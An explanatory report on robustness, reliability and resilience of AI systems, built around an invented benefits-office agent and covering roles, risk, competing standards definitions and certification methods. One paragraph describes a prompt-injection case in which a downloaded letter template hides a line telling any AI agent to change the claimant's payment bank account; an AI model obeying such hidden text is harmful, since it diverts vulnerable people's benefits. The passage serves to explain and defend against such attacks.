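# Robustness and Reliability of AI Systems: Models, Products, Compute and Supply Chains

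## The parts of an AI system and who answers for them

An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, text, recommendation or decision. This is close to the legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission. People who depend on such a system need it to be robust, meaning it keeps performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change, and reliable, meaning it works without failure for as long as it should.

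The robustness and reliability of an AI system depend on more than its model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A company builds the model into a product, which is what people use, by adding instructions, tools, data access, safeguards and an interface. The model and product run on compute, meaning chips, networks, data centres and electricity. All three depend on a supply chain of outside organisations, data, software, pre-trained models and hardware. A fault can start in any of these four parts, and a different organisation often runs each one.

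### One claim, four places to fail

Suppose a public benefits office processes claims with an AI agent bought from a software vendor. An agent is an AI product that carries out a task in several steps and selects a tool, such as a database search, at each step. The vendor pays an AI laboratory for access to the model inside the agent. The model runs in a rented cloud, in data centres whose owner sells computing time to other companies. The agent can read the office's records.

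The office is invented but plausible. The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, has published a playbook on AI agents for state and local governments (Levinson, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*, 2026). New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to streamline how people submit information for unemployment claims (Axios, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

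A woman whose employer has cut her hours applies for help with food costs. She fills in an online form and uploads a photograph of her pay slip, which shows 400 dollars for two weeks. The vendor's software converts the photograph to text and combines it with the vendor's standing instructions, the office's eligibility rules and a description of the available tools. It sends this bundle to the model. The model's output is either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up her past payments. If it is a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the bundle and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a recommendation. A caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the office sends her a letter.

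The model could misread the form and treat the 400 dollars as weekly pay. It would then put her monthly income at about 1,733 dollars instead of 867, which is over the 1,500 dollar limit, and recommend refusal. The system would not crash or show an error message. In real programmes, Axios notes, slightly different income figures on two aid applications can be enough to remove an eligible person.

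The product could also fail when the model reads everything correctly, because somebody changed a tool. For example, an update might make the lookup return income before tax instead of after tax, under the same label. The laboratory would not find this fault by testing only its model.

A compute failure would probably look different. If a data centre loses power, the agent stops and claims pile up. Everyone notices, but the office can do little except wait or go back to processing claims by hand.

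The system also has a supply chain. The vendor converts photographs to text with a free package that others wrote and published in a public repository. If an attacker publishes a tampered version and the vendor's software installs it automatically, claimants' pay slips could leak to a stranger. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, describes a similar attack. In 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the main public repository for the programming language Python. It imitated a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and stole data from the machines of those who installed it.

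The supply chain overlaps with the other three components, since the vendor buys in both its model and its compute. The term describes dependence on outsiders anywhere in the system more than it names a separate part. Plexal and GCSCC instead use five layers, from hardware up to user interfaces. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, divide the supply chain itself into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and list the roles that organisations can play in each. For data, the roles are creating it, storing it, assembling it into collections and using it. Their scheme suits someone who wants to trace a single bad output to its source. A division into model, product, compute and supply chain is coarser, but it is closer to the practical question of whom the office should call when something breaks.

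Sheh and Geappen compare the problem to food labelling. A food manufacturer records the supplier and batch number of each ingredient, so when a batch turns out to be contaminated, every manufacturer that bought it can recall only the affected products. To find the claimants affected by a tampered package, the benefits office would need a similar record of which version ran on which days. If anyone has one, it is the vendor.

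### Who controls what, and who can see it

European law names two of the roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The vendor is therefore the provider of the agent, the laboratory is the provider of the model, and the office is the deployer. Because these are roles rather than kinds of organisation, a public authority that built its own agent and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer under the text that the European Commission publishes.

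The table lists the wider group of parties involved in the invented office example. What each party can observe depends partly on contracts and local law, so the last column describes a typical arrangement.

| Party | What it controls | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the laboratory) | Training, and the release and withdrawal of model versions | Its own test results and some usage data, but rarely the outcome of a claim |
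| Product provider (the vendor) | Instructions, tools, safeguards, choice of model and software packages | A log of each step the agent takes, but little about how the laboratory trained the model |
| Cloud operator | Machines, power, cooling, network | Load, outages and hardware faults, but not whether a decision was right |
| Chip maker | Chip design and, directly or through a contractor, manufacture | Factory tests and the faults that customers report |
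| Deployer (the office) | Whether and for what to use the agent, its own records, staff review, appeals | Claims, decisions and complaints, but little of the machinery |
| Auditor | Only the conduct of its own examination | Whatever records and test access the law or a contract provides |
| Regulator | Rules and penalties within its legal powers | Documents it can demand, incident reports, complaints |
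| Affected person (the claimant) | Her own answers and the decision to appeal | The letter |

The claimant may never use the system. NIST's *Appendix A*, a description of AI roles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts people as affected even if they are only subject to decisions based on a system's output. The claimant knows the harm of a wrong refusal best but sees the least of what caused it. Developers have the reverse problem because, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out, they often do not know how others will use their systems.

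The deployer is in an awkward position between the two. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes deployers as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm can happen. It also says that no single entity controls the whole chain. Limited survey evidence points the same way. In a survey of participants in a workshop held by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations answered, and people who attend a workshop on supply-chain security are not a random sample.

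An AI system may go unexplained because the organisation using it has nobody who understands it, and not only because modern AI is opaque. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. De Liban eventually worked it out alone, so the algorithm could be explained. Many developers also treat the workings of their products as proprietary, which is another obstacle to explaining them.

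Even a simple chart of who supplies whom is hard to draw. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web and used a language model to extract supply relationships from over 13,000 documents, including news articles, press releases and company blogs. The result covers about 9,700 organisations. They call it a network because the same organisation can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another, as when a cloud company may also train models and sell applications. The search started from 36 large model developers, so coverage is densest around them, and private deals are missing. A small vendor with a contract at a county benefits office could easily be absent. Cen and colleagues also observe that when many organisations jointly produce a system, responsibility for it fragments.

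Being responsible for a decision is different from controlling or observing what produced it. Michigan uses an AI tool, MiCARA, to look for errors in applications to SNAP, the US food-aid programme, before staff approve them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which draws on reporting by the outlet Proof News, quotes a state spokesperson as saying that the eligibility specialist, "not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The tool reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found about 150,000 dollars in potential payment errors, or under nine dollars a case. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot judge how much correcting the specialists have to do. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch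 has asked the state what evidence it has that its AI works properly, and whether the AI makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with applicants whose first language is not English.

Making a caseworker responsible is reasonable if the caseworker has time to check, but they may not. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which measures SNAP payment errors, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

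### Risk, and what it means to manage it

Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The EU AI Act and NIST both define it roughly this way, though NIST also allows for good consequences. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. A common choice is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

In an invented example, the office handles 10,000 claims a month, the pay-slip error wrongly stops payment in one claim in 500, and an appeal takes 90 days. Each month, 20 households are wrongly refused, which adds up to 20 × 90 = 1,800 household-days without money. There is also a one-in-twenty chance each month of a data-centre failure that delays every payment by two days, for an average of 0.05 × 10,000 × 2 = 1,000 household-days. By this count the misread pay slips are the larger risk, although the outage would get more news coverage. The count probably understates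 the difference, because it treats 90 days without money as 45 times as bad as two days, when most households can get through a two-day delay and a household that has waited three months may have lost its home.

Severity also depends on whose harm is counted. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises existing international standards for tending to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act concerns the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. In SNAP, for example, these aims can conflict. Under a recent US law, most states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. But a finance expert pointed out to Blake that this rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. A state could therefore reduce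 its financial risk while more eligible families went without food benefits.

Risk management means systematically identifying, measuring and reducing risks, and monitoring those that remain. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups much the same work under the headings map, measure and manage, and adds a fourth, govern, for the policies and responsibilities that support the other three.

To identify the pay-slip error, someone who knows the office's claimants has to point out that many of them are paid fortnightly. To measure the error, the office could run the agent on a thousand old claims with known answers and count the mistakes. It should also count the caseworkers' mistakes on the same claims, to compare the agent with the work it replaces. To reduce the risk, the office might ask each claimant to confirm her monthly income before the agent continues, and have a caseworker check every refusal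 against the original document.

AI systems need monitoring because results from a controlled test may not hold in daily use. Amanda Renteria, who heads the non-profit Code for America, suggested to Axios that states try a system in a few small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Michigan's earlier MiDAS system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years, and when the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93% involved no fraud, according to Blake. A review of a few dozen cases should be enough to reveal an error rate that high.

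Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. NIST deliberately sets no level, saying that it depends on the use and the setting.

### Laws, frameworks, standards and contracts

Four kinds of instrument shape what the parties owe one another. Binding law, such as the EU AI Act, creates duties that courts or public authorities can enforce. A voluntary framework, such as NIST's, describes good practice that an organisation may adopt in whole or in part. A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, as agreed among experts and interested parties. Following it is usually optional unless a law or contract requires it. A contract binds the parties who sign it and may, for instance, commit the cloud operator to keep its service running for a stated share of each month.

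The contracts are likely to matter most to the benefits office from day to day, because they determine whether the vendor must announce changes to a tool, how long it keeps its logs and who may inspect them. The office signs a contract with the vendor, and the vendor signs separate ones with the laboratory and the cloud operator. The office may never see those separate contracts, and the claimant is not a party to any of the contracts.

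## Robustness, reliability and resilience defined

A requirement in the office's contract for a "robust and reliable" agent commits the vendor to very little until somebody defines the two words. A robust agent copes when, for example, a claimant sends a blurry photograph of her pay slip. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions, such as a month of ordinary claims. Resilience is the ability to withstand a disruption, limit its effects and recover, although people often use "resilient" as if it meant the same as the other two words. The office is resilient if payments still go out during a week when the cloud operator loses a data centre.

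Accuracy is how close results are to the truth. An agent that decides 95% of test claims correctly has an accuracy of 95% on those claims, but the figure does not measure how well it would handle blurry photographs or claims made next month. Availability is the share of time that people can use a service, whether or not its answers are right. Security is protection against people who try to read, change or block something without permission. Safety means not endangering people, property or the environment, however well or badly the system does its job.

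Official bodies do not agree on these meanings. In *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) describe a NIST glossary of 511 terms, 218 of which have at least two definitions. They deliberately did not pick one meaning for each term.

### The official definitions and where they disagree

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on computing. Their *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (TS 5723, 2022) covers information technology in general. NIST took most of the definitions in its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising, from that standard. ISO and IEC's *Information technology* (22989, 2022) covers AI terms, and Europe's standards bodies adopted it unchanged in 2023. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, by ISO/IEC JTC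 1/SC 42, reproduces the definitions in 22989. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, explains its own usage in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*.

| Term | NIST, from TS 5723 | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Maintaining the level of performance "under any circumstances" | Withstanding or overcoming adverse conditions, "including digital security risks" |
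| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | No definition |
| Resilience | Withstanding unexpected events or changes, or keeping functions going and degrading gracefully | Recovering quickly after an incident | No definition |

If robustness must hold "under any circumstances", no system is robust, because no agent can maintain its performance in a data centre without power. NIST's "variety" of circumstances is achievable but vague, because even three kinds of photograph would count.

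Unlike the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, NIST's definition of reliability includes a time period and a set of conditions, so an evaluator can count failures against it. A draft from BIS, India's standards body, keeps the 22989 wording but adds a "reliability level", which measures failure-free operation over a specified period under stated conditions.

Resilience has the least settled definition of the three terms. Suppose the cloud operator switches to a spare data centre during a power cut and nobody notices. The service is resilient if the word means withstanding trouble, but the switch doesn't show resilience if it means recovering quickly, because the service had nothing to recover from. NIST uses both meanings within a few lines, and TS 5723 keeps two entries each for resilience and reliability. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) of a newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering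 — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), defined resilience broadly as the ability to provide a required capability in the face of adversity, whether by avoiding, withstanding or recovering from it.

Standards also differ in how they group these properties. ISO 25010, a general model of software quality, makes availability part of reliability, while TS 5723 makes it part of information security. Another ISO and IEC model makes robustness part of reliability. A vendor's "reliability score" could therefore measure almost any of these properties.

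The disagreement over whether robustness includes resistance to attacks has the largest practical consequences. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The OECD counts resistance to such attacks as part of robustness, as does ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing. NIST lists adversarial examples under security instead, and the EU AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs of Article 15.

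There are reasonable arguments both for a broad meaning of robustness that covers accidents and attacks, and for a narrower one that separates them. A smudge on a pay slip has the same effect on a model whether it is accidental or deliberate, so someone testing only the model gains little from separating the two. But accidents are more or less random, so a model's average performance on many blurry photographs is a fair guide to how it will handle the next one. That average is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because an attacker looks for the one alteration that works and then reuses it. Stopping attackers also takes access controls, monitoring and investigators. The broad meaning still seems more useful, as long as anyone who claims robustness lists the changes that the claim covers.

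### Three simple measures

A perturbation is a change to an input or to the surroundings, accidental or deliberate. The simplest measure of robustness compares performance with and without one:

robustness ratio = performance under perturbation ÷ baseline performance

Suppose the office runs the agent on 1,000 old claims with known answers, and the agent gets 950 right. Staff then blur the pay slips and rerun the same claims, and the agent gets 855 right. The ratio is 855 ÷ 950 = 0.90. The ISO/IEC draft instead uses the drop in accuracy, which is 9.5 percentage points here (from 95% to 85.5%). It requires testers to decide before the test how large a drop they will accept. Otherwise they could choose the pass mark after seeing the score.

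The ratio should be reported with the baseline. A poor agent that gets 600 claims right with clear photographs and 590 with blurry ones has a ratio of 0.98, although it is worse than the first agent with both kinds of photograph. The ratio can also stay at 1 when errors become more harmful, for example if an agent makes 50 errors with either kind of photograph but blurring turns most of them from overpayments into wrongful refusals.

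A tester can also check whether an answer stays the same when it should, even without knowing the right answer. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system for detecting false reports. Testers randomly replace 5% of the words in each report and see whether the classification changes. AESIA worries that a few keywords could cause the system to classify a true report as false.

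Engineers write reliability as R(t), the probability that no failure happens up to time t. If T is the time of the first failure, then

R(t) = P(T > t)

The count can be in units other than hours, such as cycles or kilometres in a railway standard listed by ERA, the EU's railway agency. For the benefits agent, the natural unit is a claim. If each claim has the same probability p of a failure, and failures are independent, the probability of processing n claims without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With the invented error rate of one claim in 500, the agent has about an 82% chance of processing 100 claims without a failure and a 37% chance of processing 500. Its chance of processing a month's 10,000 claims without a failure is practically zero, so the office should plan to find and correct errors every month.

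The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful here. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, software fails because of faults in its requirements, design or implementation, or because its context changes, not because it wears out. AI errors are therefore likely to cluster on certain kinds of input. For example, the one claimant in 500 who is wrongly refused might always be someone whose employer uses an odd pay-slip layout. The agent would then wrongly refuse her every time she applied, but always decide correctly for the other 499. The average error rate would be the same as if errors were independent, but she would have no chance of a correct decision. Researchers have proposed a fuller, four-part measure of reliability for agents that carry out long tasks.

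Availability depends on how often a service fails and how long each repair takes:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

"Time between failures" here means running time, from the end of one repair to the next failure. A cloud service that runs for 500 hours on average and then takes two hours to repair has an availability of 500 ÷ 502, or 99.6%. A service that runs for 50 hours on average and takes twelve minutes to repair has the same availability. If failures occur at a constant rate, however, the first service has a 98% chance of running through an eight-hour working day without failing, and the second has an 85% chance. An office whose agent loses half-finished claims at every interruption should prefer the first service, while one that makes same-day emergency payments might prefer the second because its outages are shorter.

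Resilience as a whole has no comparable formula. Repair time measures part of it, but the office also needs to know how much work gets done during an outage. If caseworkers can process the urgent claims by hand, a two-hour repair may cause little disruption.

### Robustness of what, to what, and where

All these calculations depend on choices that the word "robust" leaves open. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the idea, shared by most definitions, that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output. They then ask what counts as small, which output matters, which changes to include and how stable the output has to be. The answers depend on what people use the system for. They conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance must hold up (robustness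 of what), against which perturbations (robustness to what), and in which environment the system operates.

To show why the first matters, they compare a filter that selects videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop may accept many false alarms to catch most thieves. If bad lighting makes the filter block more videos and the detector raise more alarms, both still do what their owners most want, even though their overall accuracy could fall.

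On the second, they note that resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus will spread.

In the benefits office, "the agent is robust" might become "For English and Spanish pay slips from employers in this county, the agent wrongly refuses at most one more eligible person in 100 when photographs are blurry, up to a stated degree, than when they are clear." The opening phrase describes the operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions that a claim covers. A claimant with a Polish pay slip falls outside it, so the office knows to send her to a caseworker.

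Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the argument with two published medical systems that use the same broad kind of neural network to find disease in images. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The second detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. This tests for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Both groups compared the same performance score before and after the attack or shift, but a good result on one test would be no evidence of how a system would do on the other.

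The example shows that two groups of researchers tested for different things, but not that each system needed only the test it got. Tissue slides also vary between hospitals, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray, so a hospital buying either system might reasonably ask for both tests. The general argument still holds, because even a hospital that wants both tests has to name them.

If every claim comes with its own conditions, systems could become impossible to compare, and vendors could choose conditions that flatter their products. Tamponi and colleagues would keep common standards. They propose a shared layer of principles and terms, with more specific standards for each field below it, and they point to existing benchmarks, which are shared sets of tests. For example, RobustBench compares models under attack, and WILDS compares them under distribution shift.

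Two agents can be compared directly if both face the same perturbations in the same environment and the office scores them in the same way, but the comparison does not produce a single ranking for all purposes. Suppose agent A has a robustness ratio of 0.95 on blurry photographs and 0.80 on unfamiliar pay-slip layouts, while agent B has 0.85 and 0.92. If blurry photographs are twice as common as unfamiliar layouts, A has the better weighted average, by 0.90 to 0.87. If unfamiliar layouts are twice as common, B has the better average, by 0.90 to 0.85. Which agent is more robust therefore depends on how common each perturbation is in the office that will use it, and a single published score would hide this.

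Comparing the robustness of several models can be easier than judging whether one model is robust enough. The ISO/IEC draft recommends some techniques only for comparison, including one that estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's decision.

The complaint about flattering conditions is harder to answer. A county benefits office cannot design its own tests for every vendor, and it would have trouble spotting an overly easy test. A body other than the vendors would have to set and update common test conditions for benefits agents. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

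### Hard cases

A model that treats every fortnightly pay slip as weekly is inaccurate on those pay slips. It is also unreliable, because it does not perform as required, and its behaviour is consistent but not "intended". Yet AESIA also describes reliability in the statistical sense, as consistency between one measurement and the next, and in that sense the model is perfectly reliable. The ISO and NIST definitions of robustness can also be met by a poor model. A model that performs equally badly with clear and blurry photographs has maintained its level of performance, so it counts as robust. An older engineering definition, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* quotes, avoids this by requiring a system to "function correctly" with invalid inputs or under stress. Anyone who uses the newer definitions should also set a minimum level of performance.

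In another case, a fraudster adds marks to a pay slip that are too faint for a caseworker to notice, and the agent reads 400 dollars as 40. The agent is not robust to this perturbation, and its security has also failed, because someone without permission changed its output. Its accuracy on ordinary claims is unchanged. Whether its reliability failed depends on the stated conditions. If the contract covers only honest claims, the vendor can argue that the agent performed as required, so the office would be wise to add attempted fraud to the conditions.

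An accurate service that goes offline is no longer available. The model's test results still hold, but they don't help a claimant who is waiting for money. The service's reliability failed as soon as it was interrupted, because it stopped performing as required. Its resilience can't be judged yet, because that depends on how soon the service returns and what the office can do without it.

Updates cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the old version of the agent got 50 of the 1,000 test claims wrong and the new version gets 30 wrong. The update fixed 40 claims, but the agent now gets 20 wrong that it used to get right. For a claimant among those 20, the system has stopped working even though neither her circumstances nor her pay slip has changed. This is a failure of reliability for her task. It is less natural to call it a failure of robustness, because the system changed and her input did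 not. Average accuracy does not reveal such failures, so testers have to compare the two versions claim by claim, or at least group by group. The ISO and IEC draft similarly requires testers to check each part of a system's domain against its own threshold.

Finally, a system can dependably pursue a harmful goal. Suppose officials who want to cut spending have the vendor instruct the agent to refuse every eligible applicant whose paperwork has a trivial flaw. The agent does so month after month, whether photographs are blurry or clear, and resumes promptly after every outage. Judged against those instructions, it is robust, reliable and resilient, and it may also be secure. It is not safe, because families who wrongly lose food money can go hungry. If the model had instead learned to make these refusals from old case files, and nobody had wanted them, the agent would also be unreliable, because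 it would not be doing what anyone intended or required. Reliability is always relative to a requirement, so when the requirement is harmful, a more reliable agent wrongly refuses more families. Under the OECD's principle, there should therefore be ways to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm.

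## Robustness of models

Suppose the requirement is a good one, and the office wants its agent to approve every eligible claimant and nobody else. The model can still make errors when its inputs differ from what its developers expected. Inputs differ for three main reasons: they vary from day to day, the mix changes over time, and some people design inputs to cause errors.

The office sees ordinary variation every day. For example, a claimant photographs her pay slip with a shadow across the first digit, and the model reads 400 dollars as 100. It would have read the amount correctly in a photograph taken in better light.

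Distribution shift is usually slower. Suppose a model wrongly decides 1% of claims from people with ordinary pay slips and 12% of claims from delivery workers, whose app produces an unusual statement. While delivery workers make up 10% of claimants, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%. If a factory closes and delivery workers become 40% of claimants, the rate rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%, even though the model is unchanged and has processed both kinds of document before.

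As for designed inputs, imagine a claimant who needs a letter from her landlord and downloads a template from a website. Whoever made the template has hidden a line of text in it that tells any AI agent to change the bank account for payments. The agent reads the hidden line along with the rest and may obey it. The claimant has no idea that it is there. (Attackers can also poison the data that a model learns from, but that is a problem of the supply chain.)

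### How far an input can move

Researchers often start from a single input, x, and ask how far it can move before the output changes. A model f is locally robust at x, within a distance ε (epsilon), if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

A single exception within that distance breaks the property, however rare it is. In its standard on formal proof, ISO (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car that must keep the label "car" under any rotation of up to five degrees. A proof of this covers only that photograph. A global property would cover every possible input, but someone must first define which inputs are valid. That is practical for an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, where each input is a meaningful quantity, but much harder for an image, where each input is a pixel value.

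For a very simple model, anyone can compute the distance by hand. Suppose a program scores claims from two features, monthly rent and monthly income, both in hundreds of dollars:

score = 4 × rent − 3 × income + 17

It approves a claim if the score is positive. A claimant with 500 dollars of rent and 900 dollars of income scores 20 − 27 + 17 = 10, so the program approves her. The inputs with a score of exactly zero form a straight line, and the shortest distance from her claim to that line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

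10 ÷ √(4² + 3²) = 10 ÷ 5 = 2, or 200 dollars

The smallest change that reaches the line lowers her rent by 160 dollars and raises her income by 120 dollars. Her score is then 4 × 3.4 − 3 × 10.2 + 17 = 0, and any further change in that direction makes the program refuse her claim. The program is therefore locally robust at her claim for every ε below 200 dollars.

That figure depends on how one measures distance. If only her income were wrong, the error would have to reach 333 dollars. If distance is the larger of the two errors instead of their straight-line combination, an error of 143 dollars in each feature is enough.

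Local robustness also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A program that approves everybody is locally robust everywhere. If the income limit is 1,500 dollars, claimants on 1,490 and 1,510 should get different answers, so a model that is locally robust at 1,490 within 20 dollars must get one of them wrong. The definition only makes sense where the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood.

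### Trying, proving and estimating

Most models are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected units with adjustable weights, and nobody can find their decision boundaries by hand. The overview that opens ISO's 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks (ISO, 2021) divides assessment methods into empirical testing, formal proof and statistical estimation.

Empirical testing relies on experiment, observation and expert judgement. The office might run the agent in one branch for a month and have experienced caseworkers review the results. A field trial can reveal problems that nobody had thought to list, such as a local employer who writes pay slips by hand, but it covers only the cases that arise during the trial.

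An attempt at a formal proof starts from a mathematical description of the model and the requirement. It can produce a proof or a counterexample, but quite often it produces neither. One technique, abstract interpretation, runs a whole range of inputs through the model at once. With the two-feature program, suppose rent is between 400 and 500 dollars and income is between 900 and 1,000. The lowest possible score is 16 − 30 + 17 = 3, which is positive, so the program approves every claim in that range, and there is no need to test each one. In a network with many layers, the technique has to overestimate the range at each layer. These overestimates accumulate, and the final range may be too wide to show whether the requirement holds.

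Exact methods avoid the overestimates but become very slow. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal activations. Language models are far larger, and most are transformers, which weigh every part of a text against every other part. ISO describes this mechanism as the hardest part of a transformer to verify.

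Statistical estimation tests a model on many sampled inputs to estimate how often the property fails. In its December 2025 draft on these methods, ISO asks testers to separate unusual inputs inside the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German of Germany, background noise is an in-domain test and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. Testing it on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect, without implying that it should work for them. The draft also treats a change of proportions as a robustness concern, as when a system meant for equal numbers of men and women is used on a group that is 80% men, which is the same problem as in the delivery workers example. Developers therefore have to keep collecting representative data after launch and rerun the checks, more often where the risk is higher. They should also recheck a model after moving it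 to hardware with different numerical precision, since rounding can change its answers.

Sampling scales to large models, but it cannot rule out rare failures. If one smudge in a million makes the model misread a pay slip, a test with 10,000 random smudges will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker might find it. Only a proof can rule out such a failure, so the office would want statistics for ordinary variation and, where possible, a proof of robustness to attack.

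### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a compromise between proof and sampling. It produces a certificate, meaning a guarantee for one input that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible version for Gaussian noise, which is random noise that follows the bell curve. Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs of pay slips into "weekly" and "fortnightly". To certify one photograph:

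1. Add random noise to every pixel, classify the result, and repeat this 100 times. Say "fortnightly" is the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count. Say 99,100 of them get the label "fortnightly".
3. Allow for luck in the sampling. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least p = 99.0%.
4. If p is no more than one half, abstain. Otherwise compute the certified radius, R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

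Here σ is the strength of the noise, and a share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The argument behind the formula uses the same geometry as the rent-and-income program. Cohen and colleagues found that, among all the classifiers that would give this count, the easiest to fool is a linear one, with a straight boundary at exactly distance R from the photograph. Moving the photograph a distance d towards that boundary lowers the share of "fortnightly" votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The real network can be no easier to fool than this worst case, so the formula requires no knowledge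 of the network's internals.

Apart from a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee wrong, no attacker can change the label within the radius, even with methods that nobody has invented yet. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained correct labels, certified at a radius of 0.5, for 49% of test images.

The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, so the vendor would have to run the vote on every claim. It does not show that the label is right. It covers one photograph, and only changes that are small when added up over all pixels. Tilting the camera a few degrees changes many pixels and can easily exceed the certified radius, although a person would barely notice. The certificate does not cover a new pay-slip layout. An attacker may also be able to push the vote close to a tie, making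 the system abstain and a caseworker step in. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while predicting from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

### Why language is harder

Pixels are numbers, so it is easy to define a distance between two photographs, and a small distance usually means that they look alike. There is no comparable measure for words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of counting changed words, but an example in the paper shows the difficulty. In a sentence that calls an airline's response to delays "thoughtful", replacing that word with "polite" can be enough to flip a language model's judgement of whether the sentence is positive.

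Certificates for text replace noise with random deletion. The system keeps a random selection of the words, masks the others or swaps in similar ones, and takes a vote over many such versions. If an attacker has changed d words out of n and the system keeps s of them, the chance that it keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) ÷ C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Whenever the selection leaves out every changed word, the model sees what it would have seen anyway, so in the worst case the attacker can shift the vote by Δ and no more. For a 20-word text of which the system keeps four, Δ is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. If 95% of the votes are for "eligible", at least 58% still are after two changes, but after three the guarantee has gone. The certificate covers any two words. To get it, the model had to decide from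 a fifth of the original text.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing "weekly" with "fortnightly" in a letter from an employer changes one word and should change the decision, while a politer version of the same letter could differ in nearly every word and should leave the decision as it was. The count also compares only texts of equal length, so the guarantee doesn't cover an added hidden sentence. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts changed tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model processes, and assumes that an attacker can't alter the structural part of the input, which may not be true of real attackers.

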